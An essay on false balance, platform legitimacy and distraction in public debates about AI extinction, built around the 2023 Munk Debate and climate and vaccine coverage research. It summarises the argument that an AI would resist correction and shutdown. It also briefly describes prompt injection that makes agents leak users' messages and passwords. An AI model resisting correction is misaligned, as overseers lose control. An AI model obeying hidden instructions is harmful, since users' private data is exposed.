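# False Balance and Legitimacy in Public Debates on AI Extinction

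## The three complaints and the debates they concern

Staged debates on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity became recurring public events in the 2020s. In a staged debate, two sides argue for and against a statement, called the motion, and the organiser picks the speakers, usually the same number for each side. Some critics object that these events make speculation look respectable and draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Others object that they make it look respectable to dismiss a serious danger.

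The Munk Debate of 22 June 2023 is a useful test of these objections. Munk Debates, a Canadian series on major policy questions, presented its audience with the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio, of the Quebec AI institute Mila, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that each speaker had six minutes to open. Short rebuttals, about forty minutes of open discussion and closing statements followed. The audience voted before and after the debate, and in the opening vote 67 percent backed the motion and 33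 percent opposed it.

### What the motion claimed, and who disputes it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to use the term mainly for extinction because most of the public argument is about that, but they note that philosophers such as Toby Ord also include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. The debate's moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, also used the term broadly, to mean the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it could never return to its earlier course.

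In interviews that Griffiths (2023) recorded with the speakers beforehand, Tegmark described three ways this could happen. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, much as people drove some rainforest species extinct by cutting down the forest for money. A malicious owner might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or people might be outcompeted, as firms with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals beat those without them, until humans are neither in charge nor needed.

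The first of these routes gets the most discussion, and Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument for it. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, just as King Midas got what he asked for and could no longer eat. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to keep running, gather resources and protect the goal itself, because a system that is switched off achieves nothing. If AI could improve its own design, its abilities might soon surpass those of humans. By the time its makers discovered that they had given it the wrong goal and tried to correct it, the system would have a reason to resist and the ability to succeed.

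LeCun and Mitchell, both on the side "against", rejected different steps of this argument. LeCun expected very powerful AI but thought it controllable. He told Griffiths that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and that superhuman intelligence will not appear by surprise when somebody turns on a machine. He said engineers would build it gradually, without any drive to dominate, and would stop if they could not make it safe. Mitchell objected to an earlier step, because she thought such AI was too remote to worry about. She said the systems of 2023 had no desires or agency of their own, and she saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. She also thought that the many layers of modern society protect it against sudden shocks.

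The motion named no date and no probability. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that on a literal reading the two sides had little to argue about, because Tegmark said his side was claiming only that the risk was above zero, and LeCun called the risk "negligible", which is also compatible with a number above zero. The two sides still disagreed greatly about the size of the risk. In von Wendt's summary, which he calls heavily biased towards the side of Bengio and Tegmark, Tegmark put the chance above 10 percent and LeCun put it at about the chance of an asteroid wiping humanity out. Whether the line-up matched expert opinion depends on which of these propositions the experts are taken to accept or reject.

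Bengio and Tegmark are risk proponents, people who hold that AI poses an existential risk serious enough to act on now. Three weeks before the Toronto debate, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

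AI ethics critics are researchers and advocates who prioritise present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation, and who object to the prominence of extinction claims. Swoboda and colleagues cite the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who regards the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. They also cite Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wants attention on misinformation, biased data and the erosion of privacy.

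Many people reject the extinction claim without sharing that agenda, and a speaker's identity is a poor guide to which complaint they are making. When Griffiths asked LeCun, who rejects the claim, about bad actors, he pointed to the removal of terrorist propaganda and hate speech from social media, where, he said, "AI is the solution, it's not the problem". An ethics critic would be unlikely to describe the industry that way. Mitchell is harder to place, since she doubts the extinction claim on scientific grounds and also worries about disinformation and bias. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserve full attention, so the ethics critics' best-known argument has served a company that they might want to regulate.

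### Proportion, admission and omission

False balance means presenting two positions as more equally supported than the evidence or expert opinion warrants. Critics of climate and vaccine coverage made the charge familiar. Either side can make it: someone who considers the extinction claim a fringe view will think that Bengio and Tegmark had too large a share of the debate, while someone who considers its dismissal fringe will think the same of LeCun and Mitchell. Either charge holds only if opinion or evidence is lopsided. If informed people are evenly divided, a debate with two speakers on each side represents them accurately.

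Expert opinion can also differ from what the evidence supports, and critics do not always make clear which of the two they mean. Mitchell's objection was about evidence. According to von Wendt, she called her opponents' concerns "ungrounded speculations", and counting the famous people who disagreed with her would not have answered that objection. Most audience members cannot judge the technical arguments themselves, however, so the spread of expert opinion is a more usable standard for them.

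The complaint of false balance can hold when the other two do not. Suppose nine in ten AI researchers had agreed with one of the two teams in June 2023. An audience that took the line-up for a fair sample of the field would have been misinformed. But the debate might not have changed any speaker's reputation, and it might not have displaced any discussion of biased or intrusive AI if the hall would otherwise have hosted a debate on foreign policy.

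Legitimacy conferral is the raising of a person's or view's standing by the mere fact of having a platform, whatever the speaker says on it. The complaint here is about who is given a platform. *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, by the philosopher Neil Levy (2019), gives the most careful account of how this might work. It starts from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far a source or opinion deserves trust rather than evidence about the subject itself. A man who finds the case for flying to Las Vegas tonight compelling should hesitate if he notices that he is drunk, because he has learned that he may be judging the arguments badly. An invitation from a respected host can instead increase trust in a speaker. The host chose her from many possible speakers, which is some evidence that she is competent and sincere. Someone who climbs on a soapbox in Hyde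 Park gains no such credit, because nobody else selected her.

In staged debates, the strength of the effect should therefore vary with the venue's prestige and with what people believe about how the host selects speakers. Adding a speaker on the opposite side does not undo the effect, because an opponent can rebut what a person says but not the fact that the organiser invited her. In replies to comments on his essay, Levy observes that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists so that they could say they had them, which was worth something to them whether or not they won. His longer article, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), treats the evidence that a platform creates as genuine, so listeners who respond to it are not making a mistake and go wrong only when that evidence happens to be misleading.

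This complaint can hold even when the first one fails. If a profession were evenly divided, two speakers a side would represent it correctly. But a debate in a sold-out concert hall could still raise the standing of a view that many in the audience had met only in films, and someone who thinks the arguments for that view are bad could object to this, however many experts accept them. The objection depends on platforms actually affecting credibility. Levy offers a philosophical argument that they do, but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The Munk Debate may have added little to the personal standing of Bengio and LeCun, who had both won the Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize. It could still have raised the standing of their views, which the definition also covers.

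The distraction claim is that attention to extinction from AI reduces the attention, money or regulation given to harms AI does now. It is a complaint about which topics go undiscussed. Mitchell made this claim during the Munk debate, and the set-up gave her some grounds for it. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Munk Debates' description of the event, mentions deepfakes, mass propaganda and the concentration of economic and political power before loss of control over AI. But the motion covered only the existential threat, so a speaker could discuss propaganda mainly by saying that it was not an existential threat.

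Swoboda and colleagues draw on opinion pieces and interviews to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today through four effects. Such talk is said to increase hype and investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, help companies frame the public conversation around future risks, and turn legislators towards developments that may never arrive. The argument depends on a trade-off between attention to extinction and attention to present harms. If talk of extinction brings new listeners to the subject of AI regulation, who then ask about bias and privacy as well, the claim fails even if many hours were spent on extinction. Even a proven trade-off would not quite complete the argument, because a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can accept that attention is limited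 and conclude that extinction should have more of it.

The distraction claim can hold even when a debate neither misrepresents expert opinion nor gives anyone credibility. Suppose experts are evenly split and the debate doesn't change the standing of its four speakers. If a newspaper gives its only AI article the next morning to the debate and drops a report on an algorithm that wrongly cut off people's benefits, the algorithm's victims still lose their coverage.

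The three complaints differ most clearly in their remedies. Munk Debates could have answered a charge of false balance with three speakers against one, or by having the moderator read out a weight-of-evidence statement describing how much evidence or expert support each side has. Neither would satisfy a critic who thinks one of the views should not have been on the stage at all. Cancelling the debate and inviting one side to give a lecture would remove the equal time but worsen the problem of standing, because the remaining speaker would have the platform to herself. An ethics critic might accept the original four speakers if a second event of the same size dealt with surveillance or labour.

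### The same complaints outside the debate hall

In February 2021, before the Munk Debate, Mitchell debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the series' podcast, on a motion that called the quest for "true AI" one of the great existential risks of the age (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). A month later, Stanford University hosted an event on the same question (Stanford HAI, *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, 2021). Independent hosts have since adopted the format. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) debated "AI doom" on a podcast with a political commentator who finds the arguments for it unconvincing. By Levy's reasoning, these events should not count equally, because Stanford lends its reputation to the speakers it chooses, while a podcast host who argues his own case has selected himself.

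News organisations publish something close to a staged debate in written form. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, has published experts' yes and no answers on AI and existential risk side by side. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University answered yes, arguing that leading models are rapidly gaining general-purpose abilities. An expert who answered no wrote that any existential risk lies in human decisions. Readers who see two answers of similar length face the same question about proportion as the audience in Toronto.

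News reports that don't present two sides can also draw a complaint that isn't one of the three. Mitchell told Griffiths that a *New York Times* report on existential risk described GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hiring a human worker to get past a test meant to block bots. She said a person had guided the model through prompts, suggested the hiring service and done all the typing. If so, the report was inaccurate, and changing the balance of airtime would not have corrected it.

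A documentary may contain no opposing speaker either, so the main issue is whether a platform should admit it. Levy's example is *Root Cause* (2019), a film that promoted the discredited idea that root-canal treatment causes cancer. He agrees with the media scholar Erica Austin that appearing on Netflix or Amazon gave the film some credibility it would not have had if its makers had uploaded it to YouTube. He thinks the effect was small, because Netflix and Amazon are not very selective.

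Critics of political panels and summits mostly make the distraction claim. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios and contrasted them with immediate, tangible risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global threats, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. This reply also has some force for a debate with a single motion. It is weaker for a summit, because governments use summits to decide what to work on next, and a subject left off the agenda may also be left out of policy.

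## How equal time misled audiences about climate change and vaccines

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from a study of four leading American newspapers. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They searched news databases, left out editorials, letters and book reviews, and randomly sampled 636 of the remaining 3,543 stories.

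They then sorted the 340 stories that dealt with the causes of warming into four groups. Of these stories, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35 percent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6 percent presented only the view that humans were contributing, and about 6 percent presented both views but emphasised doubt.

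Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They judged that the stories that mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution matched the science best. Their criticism was therefore about how much weight each view received, and a newspaper could have addressed it while still including sceptics.

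Coverage of climate change became more evenly divided just as scientists were becoming more confident. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution, and coverage did not differ significantly from the scientific view. From 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, to 2002, it differed significantly every year. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this change to politics. A small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had begun to appear in the news, and government officials, who often relied on the sceptics' findings, overtook scientists as reporters' most-cited sources.

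Reporters could write such stories without sharing the sceptics' views. A reporter on deadline seldom has the time or training to check a scientific claim, and quoting someone on each side is a way to be fair without checking. In 1995, before a United Nations climate conference, a *Washington Post* reporter described the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas. The reporter then quoted Piers Corbyn, a London weather forecaster who expected the theory of man-made warming to be "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century" by 2000.

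Boykoff and Boykoff also studied newspaper coverage of possible responses to warming. Of 367 stories, 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as distortion too, because they believed scientists agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts that the study found a real problem in how journalists described the science, but objects that it confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. The objection seems right. How much to spend on cutting emissions, and who should pay, depends partly on values, and a debate on a carbon tax could give both sides equal time without misreporting the science. The 53 percent figure is therefore good evidence of false balance, but the 78 percent figure is much weaker evidence.

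### How far newspapers gave up the practice

Most of the press later dropped the practice. The share of American newspaper stories that were balanced in this sense fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3 percent in 2006, according to a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff cited in *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017).

*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated the earlier study with a much larger sample. The team, which included Boykoff, read 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on what causes climate change, 90 percent represented the scientific consensus accurately, 150 (under 6 percent) gave natural and human causes equal weight, and 113 denied or played down the human role. The comparison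 with the earlier study is not exact, because the update included letters and editorials, but that difference could hardly explain a fall from 53 percent to under 6.

The remaining inaccuracy was concentrated in a few conservative papers. Canada's *National Post* was accurate in 71 percent of its relevant articles and the *Toronto Star* in 97 percent. In the *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, articles that denied or minimised the human role outnumbered balanced ones by about two to one. Advice about proportion is unlikely to change the mind of an editor who prints denial because he agrees with it, rather than to follow a norm of balance. McAllister and colleagues note that other researchers kept citing the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem, and argue for retiring blanket statements about balanced climate coverage.

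Brüggemann and Engesser checked 936 articles, published in 2011 and 2012 by 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, against four statements: that the planet is warming, that humans are the main cause, that this creates serious problems, and that emissions must fall. Writers challenged each statement in only 2 to 4 percent of articles, and fewer than five articles treated them as open to debate. Yet almost one article in five mentioned or quoted contrarians, the researchers' word for people who reject some part of the consensus. Journalists quoted contrarians more often than they quoted the IPCC.

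Journalists had changed how they presented contrarians. In more than 69 percent of the articles that mentioned contrarians, the journalist portrayed them negatively, for instance by pointing out that they had no expertise in climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser call this "dismissive quotation". Most of the few articles favourable to contrarians did not quote them.

So equal treatment had almost disappeared, although contrarians still got more space than their position in science justified. A reporter can quote a speaker and explain in the next sentence why few experts agree with him. This is harder in a staged debate, because the moderator is supposed to be neutral and the opposing speaker has an obvious interest in saying that few experts agree. Staged debates therefore still treat both sides equally, which most newspapers no longer do when covering the causes of climate change.

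### What balanced reports did to readers

Surveys show that the public badly underestimated agreement among climate scientists. According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the public's average guess is 67 percent, and only 13 percent of Americans know that the figure is above 90. In a 2013 survey reported in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, only 42 percent of American adults believed that most scientists think global warming is happening.

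Balanced stories had been rare in American newspapers for years by 2013, so newspaper coverage at the time probably doesn't explain this gap. People may have kept an impression they formed in the 1990s, or picked it up from television or politicians. Surveys can't separate these explanations, so researchers turned to experiments in which they controlled what people read.

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper that started a scare about a link between vaccination and autism. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that science and health journalists, who handled most of the early British coverage, kept the story in proportion, and that the scare did not intensify until 2001. Later research discredited the link, but journalists often kept presenting claims on both sides.

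Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only claims against it, one presented only claims for it, and one covered an unrelated subject. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

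In this design, someone who reads only a balanced article has no other information about what experts think, and so could reasonably conclude that they disagree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, set a harder test by giving every participant the actual tally of expert opinion.

Koehler began with films, in three experiments with about 800 Americans recruited online. Participants saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative, with labels explaining how he had chosen them. The extracts should have made almost no difference, because the tally already included those reviews. But people who read them distinguished less sharply between films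 that critics agreed were good and films that divided the critics. The effect was fairly small in the first two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations, and rose to 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each extract and so could not skip it. Reading the extracts lowered estimates for the acclaimed films by about 2 to 5 points.

Koehler then repeated the test with economics and 402 new participants. Each saw one of four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. Two had strong support. For example, 93 percent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. The other two divided the economists, such as the statement that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with which 38 percent agreed and 36 percent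 disagreed. In half of the conditions, participants again also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

For the two statements with strong support, readers of the comments thought the economists agreed less than the tally showed, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements on which the economists were divided. Even for the strongly supported statements, the effect was small, and participants could read the exact percentages on the same screen. Still, this is the most useful result for judging staged debates in general, because it is evidence that equal time misleads mainly when expert opinion is lopsided.

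Not every study has found such an effect. Koehler mentions an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which a comment from a disagreeing expert did not reliably change readers' sense of how certain the science was, although reports of contrary research results did. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, conflicting articles made readers less certain on one issue and more certain on another. Koehler's own participants had little reason to care about the answers, since they didn't know which films they were rating and few people feel strongly about surge pricing for taxis. People with firm views on climate change might find it easier to ignore an expert they disagree with. But Koehler suspects that a video of two experts arguing would distort impressions more than his short written comments did.

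### From two speakers to doubt

The usual explanation of these results starts with the audience's inability to judge the evidence. Most people cannot work out for themselves whether a vaccine is safe, so they rely on experts, and they learn what experts think mainly from the news. Koehler makes this point in *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, an essay for general readers, and the psychologist David Rapp gives the same reason for reporting expert consensus in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. Audiences therefore depend on whoever chooses the speakers.

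Suppose an interviewer invites one person who favours masks and one who opposes them. According to SESP Magazine (2022), published by Northwestern's school of education, this makes the medical community appear split 50-50. The audience treats the two speakers as a representative sample of the profession, when the interviewer picked them because they disagreed.

That would explain why people without other information go wrong, but Koehler's participants had the tally in front of them. He suggests several reasons why they still went wrong. One is that people are bad at allowing for how the evidence they see was selected. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard drew conclusions about prison guards in general, even though the researchers had told them that he was not typical. Two opposing comments may also lead people to think of an issue as having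 two sides and to lean towards an even split. Or the conflict may make people feel unsure, which then affects their estimates. Koehler's experiments do not show which of these explanations is right, but they count against a fourth, that any uninformative comment weakens the effect of the tally, because two moderate reviews did less harm than two opposed ones.

Next, the audience goes from doubting the experts to doubting the subject. Dixon and Clarke found statistical support for this step. Readers of the balanced article were less certain about vaccines, and their belief that medical experts were divided accounted for the link. This kind of analysis cannot fully establish whether that belief came before the doubt about vaccines. The article may have made readers nervous about vaccines first, and they may then have concluded that experts were nervous too.

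The last step, from doubt to weaker belief or weaker support for action, is the most disputed. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, describe perceived consensus as a "gateway belief" that influences other attitudes to climate change and its solutions. If so, changing people's estimate of the consensus should change their support for climate policy in the same direction. But *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critique of one of the main studies behind this idea, cites research by Bolsen and Druckman in which telling people about the consensus had no effect on their support for climate policies. It also cites an attempted partial replication in which telling people about the consensus did not change their beliefs about climate change either. There is stronger evidence that balanced coverage distorts people's perception of expert opinion than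 that it changes the policies they support.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) ran the experiments that come closest to a staged debate, reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. In three experiments, they showed a mock television discussion to 887 people, nearly all of them German university students. A vaccine opponent questioned the honesty of the health authorities and the safety of a vaccine against dysomeria, a disease the researchers had made up. After watching, participants thought less well of the vaccine and were less willing to have it. Schmid and colleagues also cite Dixon and Clarke's companion study of 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), as evidence that balanced articles can lower people's intention to vaccinate.

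In some versions of the discussion, three supporters of the vaccine faced three opponents, and in others five supporters faced one opponent. The researchers found no reliable difference in harm between these versions. If students had taken the number of guests as a sign of how experts were split, the harm should have been much smaller with five against one. Inattention doesn't explain the result, since about four in five students in the second and third experiments correctly recalled how many supporters had taken part. Much of the harm seems to have come from the opponent's claims, which students heard in every version.

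Merely hearing a claim can make it more believable. In the experiments in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people found sceptical claims more credible after a single repetition, even though about 90 percent of the participants accepted that humans cause climate change. An audience can therefore come away with less accurate beliefs even if it knows what experts think. This effect is different from false balance, and changing how much time each side gets would not prevent it.

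### What repaired the damage

Some scientists refuse to share a stage with creationists or opponents of vaccination, but most of the research is on ways to present both sides without misleading the audience. One way is to add a weight-of-evidence statement, such as a note that a large majority of experts in the field agree with one speaker and a small minority with the other.

Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, found in three experiments on climate change that a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus even when they read it alongside the mainstream view, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. This suggests that debate organisers cannot rely on a strong opponent to correct the audience. Stressing the expert consensus, however, reduced the weight people gave to deniers, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’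 in journalism undermines science* (2022). Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight of evidence strategies*, likewise found that telling readers where experts stand reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims produce.

Stating the weight of evidence only partly corrects the distortion. Koehler's tally was about as precise as such a statement can be, but the opposing comments still distorted what readers thought. He cites another study in which a vaguer statement, that one expert was among the few who disagreed, also failed to undo all of the harm. Presentation seems to matter too. Koehler describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which numbers did more to protect readers' beliefs about vaccines when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. A sentence from a moderator at the start of a ninety-minute debate may do little to counter two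 fluent speakers.

Schmid and colleagues compared three other remedies:

| Remedy | What students saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outnumbering | Five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each | No reliable benefit in any of the three experiments |
| Forewarning | A short text before the discussion, explaining false balance | Less harm on all three measures in one experiment and on two of three in the next; 2 to 4 percent of the variation where it worked |
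| Rebuttal | A supporter answered the opponent's claims instead of staying silent | Less harm on all three measures in both of the larger experiments; 6 to 15 percent of the variation |

Each percentage is the share of the variation in students' changes of view that a remedy explained, after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. The three measures were students' attitude to the vaccine, their intention to have it, and their confidence in its safety and in the authorities.

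These results are a problem for an organiser who wants to answer a charge of false balance with unequal teams. Five against one represents a lopsided profession more accurately than three against three, but it did not protect the audience. The researchers thought it unlikely that the majority was too small, because four to one had been enough to influence people in other research. It also made no difference whether one supporter spoke for the group or all five did. In the first experiment, extra supporters seemed to help when one of them answered the opponent, but this effect disappeared in the two larger experiments that followed.

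A good answer from the other side reduced the harm several times as much as the warning did. This gives some support to people who think that bad arguments should meet good ones in public, but an answer did not always remove the harm completely, and a speaker may be too nervous or have too little time to give one. The warning worked whether or not anybody answered, and an organiser can use the same text before every event.

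A weakness of the warning is that it explained false balance in general and left viewers to decide whether it applied to what they were about to see. It did apply in these experiments, but nobody tested the same text before a debate on which experts really were divided, where it might lead the audience to dismiss a view that deserved a hearing. The students were also better educated than most audiences and had no earlier opinion about the invented disease, and some may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

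The BBC adopted a version of the weight-of-evidence approach. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review suggesting that some of the broadcaster's science coverage gave false balance, and the BBC later held workshops for reporters. Koehler reports that in 2014 the Trust told journalists to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and make that clear to audiences. In *The Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, the columnist Katrina vanden Heuvel welcomed the BBC's effort as a rare case of a large news organisation addressing the problem.

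In 2018 BBC News told its staff they did not need to include a climate change denier for the sake of balance. The guidance still allowed sceptics to debate how fast the climate will change and what governments should do. Inkstain had drawn a similar distinction ten years earlier, between a question science has answered and the choices that follow from the answer.

### Why these cases were clear

Critics of climate coverage could say what the right proportion was because researchers had measured how much scientists agreed. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* notes that surveys of climate scientists and reviews of published papers both put agreement on human-caused warming at about 97 percent. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave about the same answer. Without such a figure, a critic who calls equal time misleading is guessing, and Koehler's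 results for the divided economists suggest the guess could easily be wrong. Anyone who makes the same charge against a debate on AI extinction needs a comparable measurement.

The climate scientists also had good evidence for the factual claim they agreed on. This matters because experts can agree for poor reasons, such as fashion or deference to senior colleagues. *A blind expert test of contrarian claims about climate data* (2016) reports a study in which economists and statisticians judged contrarian claims about climate data that had been disguised as figures on other subjects. These experts, who had no stake in the climate dispute, found the claims misleading. Researchers had similarly looked for a link between vaccines and autism and failed to confirm it.

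The case for unequal treatment gets weaker as the debate moves away from such facts. McAllister and colleagues point out that many opponents of climate policy have stopped denying that humans cause warming and now argue against particular measures. Some of these arguments may be bad, but a journalist can't dismiss them by citing the 97 percent consensus, because it concerns the cause of warming, not policies such as fuel taxes.

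Some people also deliberately exploited the norm of balance in climate coverage. In 1998, the press obtained a leaked draft plan that representatives of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups had put together at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the planners wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a budget of $600,000 for media relations. They would judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, a measure very similar to the one Boykoff and Boykoff later used.

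An earlier example is the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the scientific consensus. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker report that many of its 105 signatories worked in fields unrelated to climate and that 12 denied having signed it. Efforts like these work well when reporters quote one person from each side, because the organisers need to persuade only a few scientists to have a second opinion available for every story.

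The vaccine scare grew without an industry campaign of this kind. The Columbia Journalism Review attributed much of the scare in Britain to Wakefield himself and to the prime minister, Tony Blair, who would not say whether his baby son had been vaccinated. In the United States, concern was already building among parents and some doctors before Wakefield's paper. Readers in Dixon and Clarke's study still came away less certain after a balanced article. An organised campaign makes false balance more common and harder to remove, but equal time can mislead people even when everyone involved is sincere.

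## The complaint that debates give extinction claims undeserved standing

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas in March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people in AI how frightened he should be. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review for Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance, the fault that critics had found in climate coverage. About a month later, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". The AI ethics critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to ridiculing the panel.

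All three complain that a prominent platform made a baseless idea look respectable, but they are not allies. Weiss-Blatt criticizes what she calls "AI panic", and she also attacks claims the ethics critics make about present harms.

### The AI ethics critics

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made a moral argument in a 2023 interview with Slate, which the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length. She said that AI systems already threatened or harmed low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that waiting for a danger that reaches everybody implies that these harms "don’t matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

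This argument does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone. People who warn of extinction can answer that they want action now, and that extinction would kill low-wage workers too. Whittaker's point is stronger against audiences or governments that ignored complaints about biased systems for years and began to listen only when speakers described a danger to everybody.

Whittaker also uses the word "existential" for a present danger. Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, reports her warning about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent may need access to the user's messages, contacts and passwords, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that cause the agent to reveal them. Signal's encryption does little to protect messages if an agent on the same phone can read them. She was talking about the survival of Signal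 and other apps, and she has shown no sign of thinking AI is a rival species. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said that chatbots "are not conscious beings".

Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject the extinction claim itself. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they hosted Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, and played clips of Sanders and three of his guests: Max Tegmark, who had argued for the motion in the Munk Debate; the AI researcher David Krueger; and Zeng Yi from China.

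Sanders told his audience that many scientists believed humans could lose control of AI. Bender asked about all the scientists who think this is nonsense. Maréchal objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons because states have built and tested them, while nobody has built a superintelligence. She added that nobody talks about bombs as if they made decisions, but the panel treated AI as the source of the danger and said too little about the people who build, deploy and profit from it. Hanna made a similar complaint about Krueger's description of systems acting for long periods without oversight. She wanted to know who was connecting such systems to critical services and giving up control over them.

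The Sanders panel was not a staged debate, and it did not give the two sides equal time. The sharpest disagreement in the clips came when Zeng suggested that a superintelligence might be kind. Bender's question about the missing scientists is in effect a request for an opponent, and the Munk Debate had two. But Maréchal also said that existential risk from AI is "made up", and if she is right, adding an opponent would still mean debating an invented danger. The ethics critics' complaint therefore supports two different remedies, adding opponents or leaving the topic out, and nobody on the podcast chooses between them.

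### The critics of "AI panic"

Weiss-Blatt explicitly alleges false balance. Her main example is that the film features both Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning about AI risk.

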